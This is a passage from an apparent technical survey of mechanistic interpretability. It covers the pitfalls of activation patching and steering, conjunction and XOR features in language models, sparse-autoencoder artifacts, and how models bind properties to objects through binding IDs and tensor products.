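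A sparse autoencoder may learn this direction. Describing h with v₁ and v₂ takes a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2, while describing it with u takes √2, or about 1.41. Both descriptions reproduce h exactly, so the penalty on total activity favours u. Shi and colleagues note that, for this reason, a sparse autoencoder can use a single direction for a conjunction whether or not the model uses that conjunction as a unit.

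To avoid the problem, researchers can first subtract from the proposed direction everything that lies along v₁ and v₂. In this example nothing remains, so there is no combined feature to test. If something does remain, they can remove or add only that part and use probes to check that A and B have not changed.

Removing a combined concept gives weaker evidence than inserting one, because many kinds of damage can stop a behaviour but damage rarely produces a particular answer. Swapping in the same concept from a different input tests whether later layers respond to the concept itself or to details of what produced it. For example, "Texas" should have the same effect whether the model reached it from Dallas or from Houston. But the answer would also stay the same if later layers ignored the replaced direction. The test therefore also needs a swap that should change the answer, such as using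 a feature recorded for a different combination like "male lecturer".

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which the normal activation vectors fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. They prove that something similar happens for almost any shape if researchers patch enough pairs, and they found activations outside the normal distribution with three common methods.

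Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from harmful departures from a network's normal activations. A change along a direction that later layers ignore is harmless, but one that pushes a later unit over a threshold it never crosses on real inputs can produce the expected answer by a route the network does not normally use. In the two-by-two test, this harmful kind is most likely in the condition with both concepts. For example, steering with two equally strong directions at right angles moves the activation vector √2 times as far as steering with either one alone. An apparent interaction between the concepts may then come from the activations leaving their normal range.

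### Other components compensate

Removing a feature can also leave the behaviour intact even though the feature normally helps cause it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads, though the compensation was incomplete and noisy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the activations of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with ones from a changed prompt harmed performance on the indirect-object task less than replacing only those of the 26 heads known to perform it.

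Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on for this to happen. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false, in each of which one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength (+1) through zero to a full reversal (−1), and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the verdict. The contributions followed straight lines:

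contribution = constant + γ × signal strength

Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 52 had a negative γ, meaning they push against the main neurons even in a normal run. Removing the main signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the range.

In models with two main neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakening both could change the rest of the network by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. They attribute the excess to redundancy, since the other neuron still carries the signal when only one is weakened. A researcher using the two-by-two test could therefore find an interaction between two copies of the same information.

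### Waking an unused pathway

Patching can even succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit contains x, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third transmits the number. Now take x = 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the activation for x = 5, which is (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0):

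h = (3, 2, 1), output = 2·2 + 1 = 5

The patch takes the difference from the first unit and uses it to activate the second, leaving the third unchanged. The output is still exactly what it would be for x = 5, which makes the direction seem to carry x. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended, to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. They searched the residual stream and one layer's feed-forward step, which seemed to play no significant part in the task. In the table, a shift of 0% means patching did not change the relative likelihood of the two names, and a shift above 100% means the model rates the wrong name as more likely on average.

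| Patch | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward step: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Feed-forward step: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward step: direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

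The inert part of a direction in the feed-forward step is the part that the step's output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that the reading matrices map to zero. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its inert part. If the network uses the direction, what remains should have the same effect. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect, while the one in the feed-forward step lost most of it.

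Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units, and that a method that changes only 4.2% of answers has found nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference, because several components often share a task and one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

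The reply also applies the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees transmits x. Removing the inert part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But if the shortened direction is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 again, and so does the patch along the misleading direction. The test can distinguish good directions from bad ones in GPT-2 small, but not in the small network, whose output depends on only one direction.

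### When a successful intervention is faithful

In both halves of the table, a single direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. If you split an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the feed-forward step, the direction's effect was 46.7% and the whole activation's was −8%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

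Training a direction to produce a target answer tends to select one that works in a way the network normally doesn't, because the training objective rewards any increase in that answer's probability. For film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the effect of the whole input instead, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend patching the whole activation as a reference because this involves no training. A researcher studying combinations could similarly train a direction for "A and B" that produces the behaviour even though the network never combines the two.

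In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could notice such a mistake. They gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. They could then switch the pathways off to determine which of about 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

Checking whether the changed activation looked normal did not help detect successes through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen scored each check by how often it ranked one of these successes as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that successes through hidden pathways tended to look more normal than genuine ones.

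A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited every later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The check scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range. But when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in only some of these cases.

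The risk that a successful intervention depends on neurons outside their normal range varies. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions did. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in a grammar task, but only when the interventions used directions trained to avoid the part of the activation that normally carries the information.

### Controls

Adding a large vector to a model's activations can change its output whatever the vector's direction, so a steering experiment needs random vectors of the same size for comparison. Kadu and colleagues used a similar baseline because random candidates sometimes came close to the tenfold advantage they found for joint patching. They compared each predicted interaction with 200 random ones from the same run, and it exceeded 95% of them in 180 of 185 runs. To test a feature that combines A and B, researchers should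 also add A and B separately at the same size, because one of them alone may produce the effect.

Testing an intervention at several strengths shows whether its effect grows steadily or appears only after an extreme change. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured steering in six models by the slope of the model's preference against the strength of the added direction. The slope varied widely between concepts. It was generally steeper where examples with and without the target behaviour were far apart in representation space compared with the spread within each group (a correlation of 0.76), though the paper cautions that this does not establish a cause. For combinations, the shape of the curve also matters, because a feature such as ReLU(a + b − 1) stays at zero until a + b exceeds 1, and a single slope would average over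 that threshold.

Researchers also need to test the direction on inputs they did not use to find it. If they found "woman in a medium-income job" using accountants, they should test it on lecturers and nurses. This guards against directions that work only for the original examples, but it does not show that the network normally uses them. Liu and Chen tested their interventions on new inputs, but in the pronoun task, hidden pathways that pushed neurons out of range still accounted for 81 to 100% of the successes of directions trained with those pathways present.

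## Do models compute separate features for combinations of concepts?

A single neuron can compute a new feature from two concepts, and a network can do this for every pair of concepts with surprisingly few neurons. Showing that language models do this is harder, because a probe may detect a combination that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

### One neuron for one pair

Take the neuron c = ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. There are four possible inputs:

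| a | b | a + b − 1 | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Logicians call this operation conjunction, or AND. Once the network has stored c, later layers can get other combinations from weighted sums:

a or b = a + b − c

exactly one of a and b = a + b − 2c

The second of these is the exclusive-or (XOR), which no linear probe can identify without c. The probe would need a score, w₁·a + w₂·b + k, that is positive when exactly one concept is present and zero or negative otherwise. Then w₁ + k and w₂ + k would both be positive, and so would their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2k. But the score with neither concept present, k, and the score with both present, w₁ + w₂ + k, would each be zero or negative, and so would their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2k.

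A linear probe can compute AND from a and b, but it can compute XOR perfectly only if the activation vector also contains something that depends on both concepts. If the vector stores only a and b, and the four cases are equally common, the probe's accuracy on XOR is at most 75%. It can reach 75% by computing "a or b", which matches XOR in three of the four cases.

Using one neuron per pair soon becomes expensive. A thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion.

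### Many pairs with few neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that computes AND for every pair of concepts with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the concepts and subtracts 1, so its output is positive if at least two of them are present. One neuron's output is ambiguous because any two of its concepts could have caused it, but averaging the outputs of several neurons that have both "French" and "music" in their subsets gives a good estimate of "French and music".

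For example, suppose there are 1,000 concepts and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 5% chance of including each concept. Any two concepts then share 25 neurons on average. If only "French" and "music" are present, all the neurons they share output 1, so the average output is 1. If "French" and "tax" are present instead, only about 5% of those shared neurons also include "tax" and respond, so the average is about 0.05. The network can therefore compute almost 500,000 conjunctions with 10,000 neurons, but only when few concepts are present. If "French" and nine concepts other than "music" are present, the average for "French and music" rises to about 0.45.

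These are typical values, and a guarantee for every pair takes more neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove how the number of neurons needed grows with the number of concepts, m, when there is a fixed limit on how many concepts are active at once. If each concept has its own input dimension, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a single layer needs about √m neurons. The larger figure in the paper's abstract, m^(2/3), is what the theorems require for deep networks that carry out many steps in a row. These networks alternate computing layers with layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1, which keeps small errors from growing from layer to layer.

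The growth rates leave out constants and logarithms, which can be large. Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor log⁸ m in the first theorem is about 25 billion for a million concepts. The number of neurons also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so for an error of 0.1 the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than one per pair of concepts. The theorems also assume that concepts are either on or off, and that someone chooses the weights by hand.

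In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute new features. A layer can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with its width, but computing new ones takes many more neurons. Suppose a network design must be able to produce any requested list of M conjunctions, in any order. The network's weights have to encode which list was requested, which takes about M·log M bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so n must be at least about √(M·log M). This means n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit. The network of Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons because it always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute.

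Training may not find such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. The network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that this advantage was a side effect of mixing the inputs into the target, and that it disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the unmixed task, and it handled half the inputs and dropped the others. It learned to share neurons among all 100 inputs only when the training loss penalized large errors more heavily than the usual squared error. Each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs.

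### Combinations that nobody trained

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair readable. Four neurons with weights of +1 or −1 illustrate why:

½ · [ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)]

The expression is exactly AND. When both concepts are present, the first term is 2 and the others are 0, so the result is 1. When only a is present, the first and third terms are both 1 and cancel. When neither is present, every term is 0.

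A wide random layer contains many neurons of each of these four kinds. A probe can read AND by giving a positive weight to neurons that both concepts push in the same direction and a negative weight to the rest. Other active concepts add noise, which averages out as the layer gets wider. Such a probe can succeed even if training never favoured the combination and no later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain a surprising result Marks reported in 2024.

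### The exclusive-or experiment

Marks set out to disprove a suggestion that language models represent the XOR of two features even when it isn't useful. Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, on about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement then had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

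Marks recorded the layer 14 activation vector at the final full stop of each statement, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The probes could read the XOR of "Alice" and "not" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious reason to compute it. They did equally well on the XORs of other pairs. In another version, random text ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and probes could again read the XOR of the two choices.

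Marks then shuffled the model's weights, which kept their overall distribution but destroyed what the model had learned. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", since a given word always starts from the same embedding, but the probe for their XOR no longer beat the 75% baseline. The original result therefore depended on something the model had learned.

Models probably represent the XOR of two concepts much more weakly than the concepts themselves. Suppose someone trains a probe for a only on examples where b is absent. On these examples, a XOR b is identical to a, so if the two were equally prominent, the probe would rely on both equally. Once b was present, a XOR b would be the reverse of a, the two signals would cancel, and the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%. Probes mostly don't fail this way. For example, Marks's probe for truth, trained only on statements with "Alice", also worked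 on statements with "Bob". In LLaMA-2-13B, the activation vectors varied most along the direction for "not" and third most along the direction for "Alice", while the XOR of the two became visible only from about the sixth direction.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) finds a similar difference in a toy model of the all-pairs AND task. Linear readouts can recover both a single concept and an XOR, but the weight vector for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so the probe will tend to detect the single concept rather than the XOR.

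### Why XOR might be readable

Models may compute some XORs because they are useful. "Not" reverses the truth of a statement, so the truth of a negated statement is the XOR of "not" and the truth of the original. A model might therefore learn to combine "not" with many other features. The XOR of "true" and "banana" seems less useful, unless early layers compute many combinations in case later layers can use them.

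The XOR may also be a by-product of other features. A feature for "Michael Jordan", separate from those for "Michael" and "Jordan", is useful to a model, and it lets a probe read the XOR of the two names. Unrelated words have no such feature, but many other features might each correlate slightly with the pair, and a probe could add up these weak signals. Marks considered this the most likely explanation but had reservations, because near-perfect accuracy would require either many such features or very little noise. The explanation fits the result with shuffled weights, since a shuffled model computes no useful features.

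A further possibility is that a model represents each concept slightly differently when the other is present. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among tokens. If one head copies information from "Alice", it might give that token half of its attention. If the same head also copies from "not", each of the two tokens might get only a third. Other heads copy from "Alice" alone and don't change. The total contribution of "Alice" then points in a slightly different direction when "not" is present:

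h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + a·b·(small change)

The product a·b is AND, so a probe can use the small change to read XOR. On this account, the combination is an unneeded side effect of two computations that aren't fully separate in the model, which would also explain why the signal is weak.

The random-weights theorem is another possible explanation, but the experiment with shuffled weights counts against it. So does a small test with random networks, in which XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. However, every feature was active in that test's inputs, whereas the theorem assumes that few are.

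An early attempt to repeat the result had little success. Another researcher combined the "Alice" and "Bob" prefixes with the sentiment of product reviews in a different model. Probes read each property with more than 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR, no better than the baseline. The researcher had little confidence in this preliminary result, but it suggests that whether probes can read an XOR depends on the model and the features.

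Given the argument about linear probes, Marks's result is good evidence that LLaMA-2-13B's activation vectors contain something that depends on both concepts. But nobody in this exchange removed the XOR direction or used it to steer the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether any later layer responds to it.

### Combinations that sparse autoencoders create

A sparse autoencoder may contain an entry that responds only to French texts about music. This is weak evidence that the network itself computes the combination, since the autoencoder's penalty on total activity favours such merged entries whether or not the network does.

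Suppose a network stores ten languages and twenty topics, and the activation vector for each text is the sum of a language vector and a topic vector. A dictionary of 30 entries can reproduce every activation vector exactly with two active entries, while a dictionary of 200 entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry. If the dictionary has enough room, training will favour the 200 combinations, even though the network only added two concepts. Researchers call this feature splitting, because the entry for "French" splits into entries such as "French music" and "French tax".

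Absorption is a related problem that arises when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" begins with S. An SAE might have one entry for words that begin with S and another for "short". It can activate fewer entries by including the S direction in the "short" entry and leaving the general entry inactive. The general entry then responds to words that begin with S, except for "short". A researcher might wrongly conclude that "short" suppresses the network's feature for S.

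Good scores on standard tests don't rule out these problems. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several. They also report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

Merged entries also appear when the network does compute a separate feature for the combination. Suppose it adds a third direction, v₃, whenever "French" and "music" occur together, so that h = v₁ + v₂ + v₃, with all three at right angles. The penalty would again be lower for one merged entry than for three separate ones.

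Subtracting the parts along v₁ and v₂ from the merged entry distinguishes the two cases. Nothing is left if the network only added the concepts, but a remainder of length 0.58 is left if it also added v₃. Researchers can look for such decompositions across a whole dictionary by training a second SAE on the entries of the first. A remainder is only a candidate for a combined feature, because it could be a third concept that often appears with the other two.

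### Adding interactions to the decoder

An ordinary SAE can represent a combination only by giving it an entry of its own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, change the decoder, the part that rebuilds the activation vector, so that pairs and triples of features can contribute directions of their own:

x ≈ b + Σ zᵢ·dᵢ + λ₂·Σ zᵢzⱼ·dᵢⱼ + λ₃·Σ zᵢzⱼzₖ·dᵢⱼₖ

Here each z is the strength of a feature and each d is a direction. The product zᵢzⱼ is zero unless both features are active, so the direction dᵢⱼ appears only when they occur together. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary SAE. In one example, features for "star" and "coffee" interact in a text about Starbucks, a concept that is more than the sum of the two.

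With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own freely chosen direction. PolySAE instead builds every pair's direction from a small set of shared directions, for example 64. In this example, each feature has a list of 64 numbers, one for each shared direction. For a pair, the decoder multiplies the two features' lists entry by entry and uses the products as weights on the shared directions. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

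Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three types of SAE on four language models. They tested how well the best single feature could classify texts, for example by topic or sentiment. PolySAE raised scores by about 8% on average, but the gains varied. With one type of SAE, the average score rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 small but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma-2-2B. These tests don't use the interaction terms, so the higher scores suggest that the individual features became cleaner. The scores are only indirect evidence that the model stores combinations.

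Reconstruction is a more direct test. If activation vectors contained many directions specific to pairs of concepts, a decoder with terms for pairs should reconstruct the vectors more accurately than one without them. In the twelve comparisons, PolySAE's error was lower in three, equal in two and higher in seven, and the differences were small. Its limited set of shared directions may have missed some combinations, but these results provide no evidence that the vectors contain many pair-specific directions.

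Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the interaction terms just reflect which features occur together. The strength of a pair's interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two features were active together (a correlation of 0.06). In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they were active together. Some of this difference is expected, because covariance itself measures how features vary together, while interaction strength comes from the decoder's weights. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched a concept made from both features, and 12% scored above 0.9.

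Koromilas and colleagues tested 27 combined concepts by steering GPT-2 small, with 12 prompts for each. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil", for example, led the model to name the Keystone pipeline when asked about a controversial cross-border project. Steering with PolySAE's directions made the intended word more likely relative to other words in 230 of the 324 cases, and it beat ordinary SAE directions for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the experiment added only the two individual directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, not the interaction direction dᵢⱼ, so it does not test whether the model uses the interaction that PolySAE found. It does show that adding two concepts' directions can push the model towards a compound. Later layers may have combined the two concepts, or each may have separately made "Keystone" more likely.

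### A separate code for integration?

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) makes the bolder proposal that networks encode both which concepts are present (feature identity) and how they combine (feature integration) in the same activation vectors. For example, "surprise" would combine with "birthday" to produce joy and with "diagnosis" to produce anxiety. What looks like interference between features might then partly be information about how they combine.

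Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 50,000 features on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second component used those features to predict what the SAE did not reproduce. It had a linear part, which added up individual features, and a nonlinear part, which used products of pairs of features. Adding this component to the trained SAE reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, and training the two together reduced it by 41%.

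Most of the improvement came from the linear part of the correction, not from combinations of features. In the version trained in two steps, the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction and the nonlinear part, which contains the products of features, made up 4.5%. For the version trained together, Claflin replaced the model's activations with their reconstructions and measured how much less this distorted the output probabilities than the SAE alone did. The linear part reduced the distortion by 50.9%, the nonlinear part by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear part gained only one percentage point. An ordinary SAE with more features might have captured much of this improvement.

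The behavioural evidence comes from an experiment with texts that were either formal or casual and either emotional or neutral. Claflin trained another SAE on the nonlinear part, chose the feature that varied most across the four conditions, and fixed its strength at several levels. This changed the scores of four groups of words, such as "perhaps" (formal and neutral) and "totally" (casual and emotional), in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion did not explain (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part or a comparison feature produced no such interaction.

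This supports the proposal more directly than reconstruction does, but the experiment tested only one selected feature in one model with 3 billion parameters. In the texts that activated the integration features most strongly, the features mostly seemed to respond to words like "that" or to closing brackets, so it is unclear what they represent. The experiment also changed a component that Claflin had added to reconstruct the activations, and the model may not have a corresponding feature of its own.

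### Features for pairs of final digits

Arithmetic is a clearer case, because a model cannot get the last digit of a sum by adding up separate effects of each digit. The sums 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both end in 5, while 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 do not. Suppose each digit added a fixed amount to the score for "ends in 5". The scores for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 would then add up to the same total as the scores for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, so the first two could not both be higher than the last two. The model therefore has to combine the digits, for the same reason that a linear probe cannot read XOR.

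Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum as roughly 92. Another contains a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature activates another for sums ending in 5. Together the two pathways give 95. The researchers compare features like the one for 6 and 9 to entries in a lookup table, since each responds to particular pairs of digits. They found these features by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when each feature was active.

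The feature for 6 and 9 also responds outside explicit arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that the measurement would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995.

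Lindsey and colleagues tested this feature in the citation example. Suppressing it had only a weak direct effect on the output but weakened later features for the sum enough to change the predicted year. They then replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is the change we would expect if later layers use the feature. This result is stronger evidence than the suppression alone.

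The result comes from a few selected examples. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found the features in a simplified copy of the model before testing them in the model itself. Other models may combine digits differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises. They propose that the models add numbers by manipulating these curves, much as one adds times on a clock.

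For final digits, the clock can have ten positions, 36 degrees apart. The digits 6 and 9 are then at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540 degrees. That is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. To calculate the position of the sum from the positions of the two digits, the model needs products:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

In this account, models have no separate entry for each pair of digits, but the result still depends on both numbers jointly. Models therefore combine the numbers in both accounts, though the form of the combination differs.

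### Which combinations models use

The cases differ in how far researchers tested the combination itself, as opposed to the concepts that form it.

| Case | Strongest test of the combination | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AND in networks with random weights | Proof that a linear readout exists | Decodability only |
| XOR in LLaMA-2-13B | Linear probe | Decodability only |
| Interaction terms in PolySAE | Interpreting the learned terms; steering used only the individual directions | No test of use |
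| Integration feature in OpenLLaMA-3B | Fixing one feature of an added component | Weak evidence of use |
| Final digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing the feature and swapping in another | Use, in the example tested |

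## How does a model record which property belongs to which object?

A picture of a red square and a blue triangle contains the same four concepts as a picture of a blue square and a red triangle. If a network represented each picture by adding up the directions for its concepts, both pictures would have the same activation vector:

red + square + blue + triangle = blue + square + red + triangle

If a model represented a scene only by adding together the vectors for its colours and shapes, no later layer could recover which shape was red. Recording which property belongs to which object is called binding, and the difficulty of doing this with vectors is the binding problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem in sentences with "cats chase dogs", whose word vectors have the same sum as those of "dogs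 chase cats".

### Three ways to keep the pairing

The network could use a separate feature for each pair, such as one direction for "red square" and another for "blue triangle". A conjunction neuron can compute such a feature, but only from a vector that describes one object. If its input were the sum above, it would detect "red" and "square" in both pictures. Six colours and six shapes would also require 36 features, and if these are unrelated, nothing the network learns about red squares carries over to red triangles.

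Paul Smolensky proposed tensor products in 1990. Each item in a structure, the filler, has a position in it, the role. Here the colours are fillers and the shapes are roles, and each has its own vector:

red = (2, 1), blue = (1, 3), square = (1, 1), triangle = (1, −1)

To bind a colour to a shape, one multiplies every entry of the colour by every entry of the shape. The vectors for the objects in a picture then add up:

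| | Colour × shape's first entry | Colour × shape's second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Blue triangle | 1, 3 | −1, −3 |
| **Both** | **3, 4** | **1, −2** |
| Blue square | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Red triangle | 2, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Both** | **3, 4** | **−1, 2** |

The first half is the sum of the colours, which is the same for both pictures. The second half records the pairing and changes sign when the colours swap. Adding the two halves and dividing by 2 gives the square's colour in the first picture, (2, 1), or red. Subtracting the second half from the first and dividing by 2 gives the triangle's colour, (1, 3), or blue. This recovery is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The drawback is size, since a colour vector and a shape vector with 100 entries each have a product with 10,000 entries.

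A third option is to attach tags. "Red" and "square" get one tag, "blue" and "triangle" get another, and the network finds the colour of the square by looking for the colour with the same tag. Tags don't help if the network adds all the items and tags into one vector, because the sum is the same whichever tag went with which item. The items have to stay in separate vectors, as words do in a transformer, so that an attention head can compare their tags.

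### Tags in language models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such tags, which they call binding IDs. They told the open model LLaMA-30B that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the vector at each word is a sum:

vector at "Alice" = Alice + first tag for names

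vector at "France" = France + first tag for countries

They estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging the first country's vector and the second country's vector separately over many prompts, then subtracting the first average from the second. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's swaps the tags without changing the countries. They did the same for names.

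| Tags swapped | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model answer with the other person's city. Swapping both sets restored the correct answers, so the intervention had not merely damaged the vectors. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

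The tags also work across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original tags with other vectors, including tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors. Guessing would give 33%. They found tags in every sufficiently large model from the two families they tested, but they also describe a question-answering task that a model solves in another way.

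Small networks can learn tags from scratch. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on lists of arbitrary pairs. Swapping the tags switched the answer in 100% of cases, even in a network without attention, although nobody knows how that network implements tags. The figure fell to 44% when each token in the training data was always an entity or always an attribute, and to 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens. Varied training data therefore seems to matter more for tags than the transformer design.

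### Longer lists need more than order

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) links tags to the order in which items appear. It identifies a part of the activation vector that mainly encodes this order, and changing that part changes which items the model pairs. This is compatible with another result from Feng and Steinhardt, that altering the position information of words the model had already processed changed its answers little. The model may assign tags by order as it reads and then rely on the tags alone.

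Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested what happens in longer lists. Their method is easiest to see with four pairs:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They patched the vector at the last token of the other prompt into the original run. If this vector carries "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

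The model used all three signals. In lists of 20 groups with three items each, order determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. For the middle groups, the model relied more on the item named in the question or on the pointer, and many of its remaining answers came from groups close to the correct position. The pattern held in nine models, and a formula that mixes the three signals predicted the output probabilities with 95% agreement. The near-perfect swaps with two pairs therefore overstate how much a single kind of tag explains.

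### Evidence for tensor products

Language models also gather information about a whole sentence in one vector, for example at the full stop. Tags alone could not preserve the pairing there. McCoy and colleagues tested whether tensor products describe such vectors. They fitted this formula to seven large language models:

h ≈ W·(sum of filler × role products) + b

W is a matrix that resizes and reshapes the products, and b is a constant offset. Replacing a model's own vectors with the formula's output changed the model's behaviour only slightly. Editing a sentence about a clever doctor helping a lawyer could also make the model treat the lawyer as the clever one.

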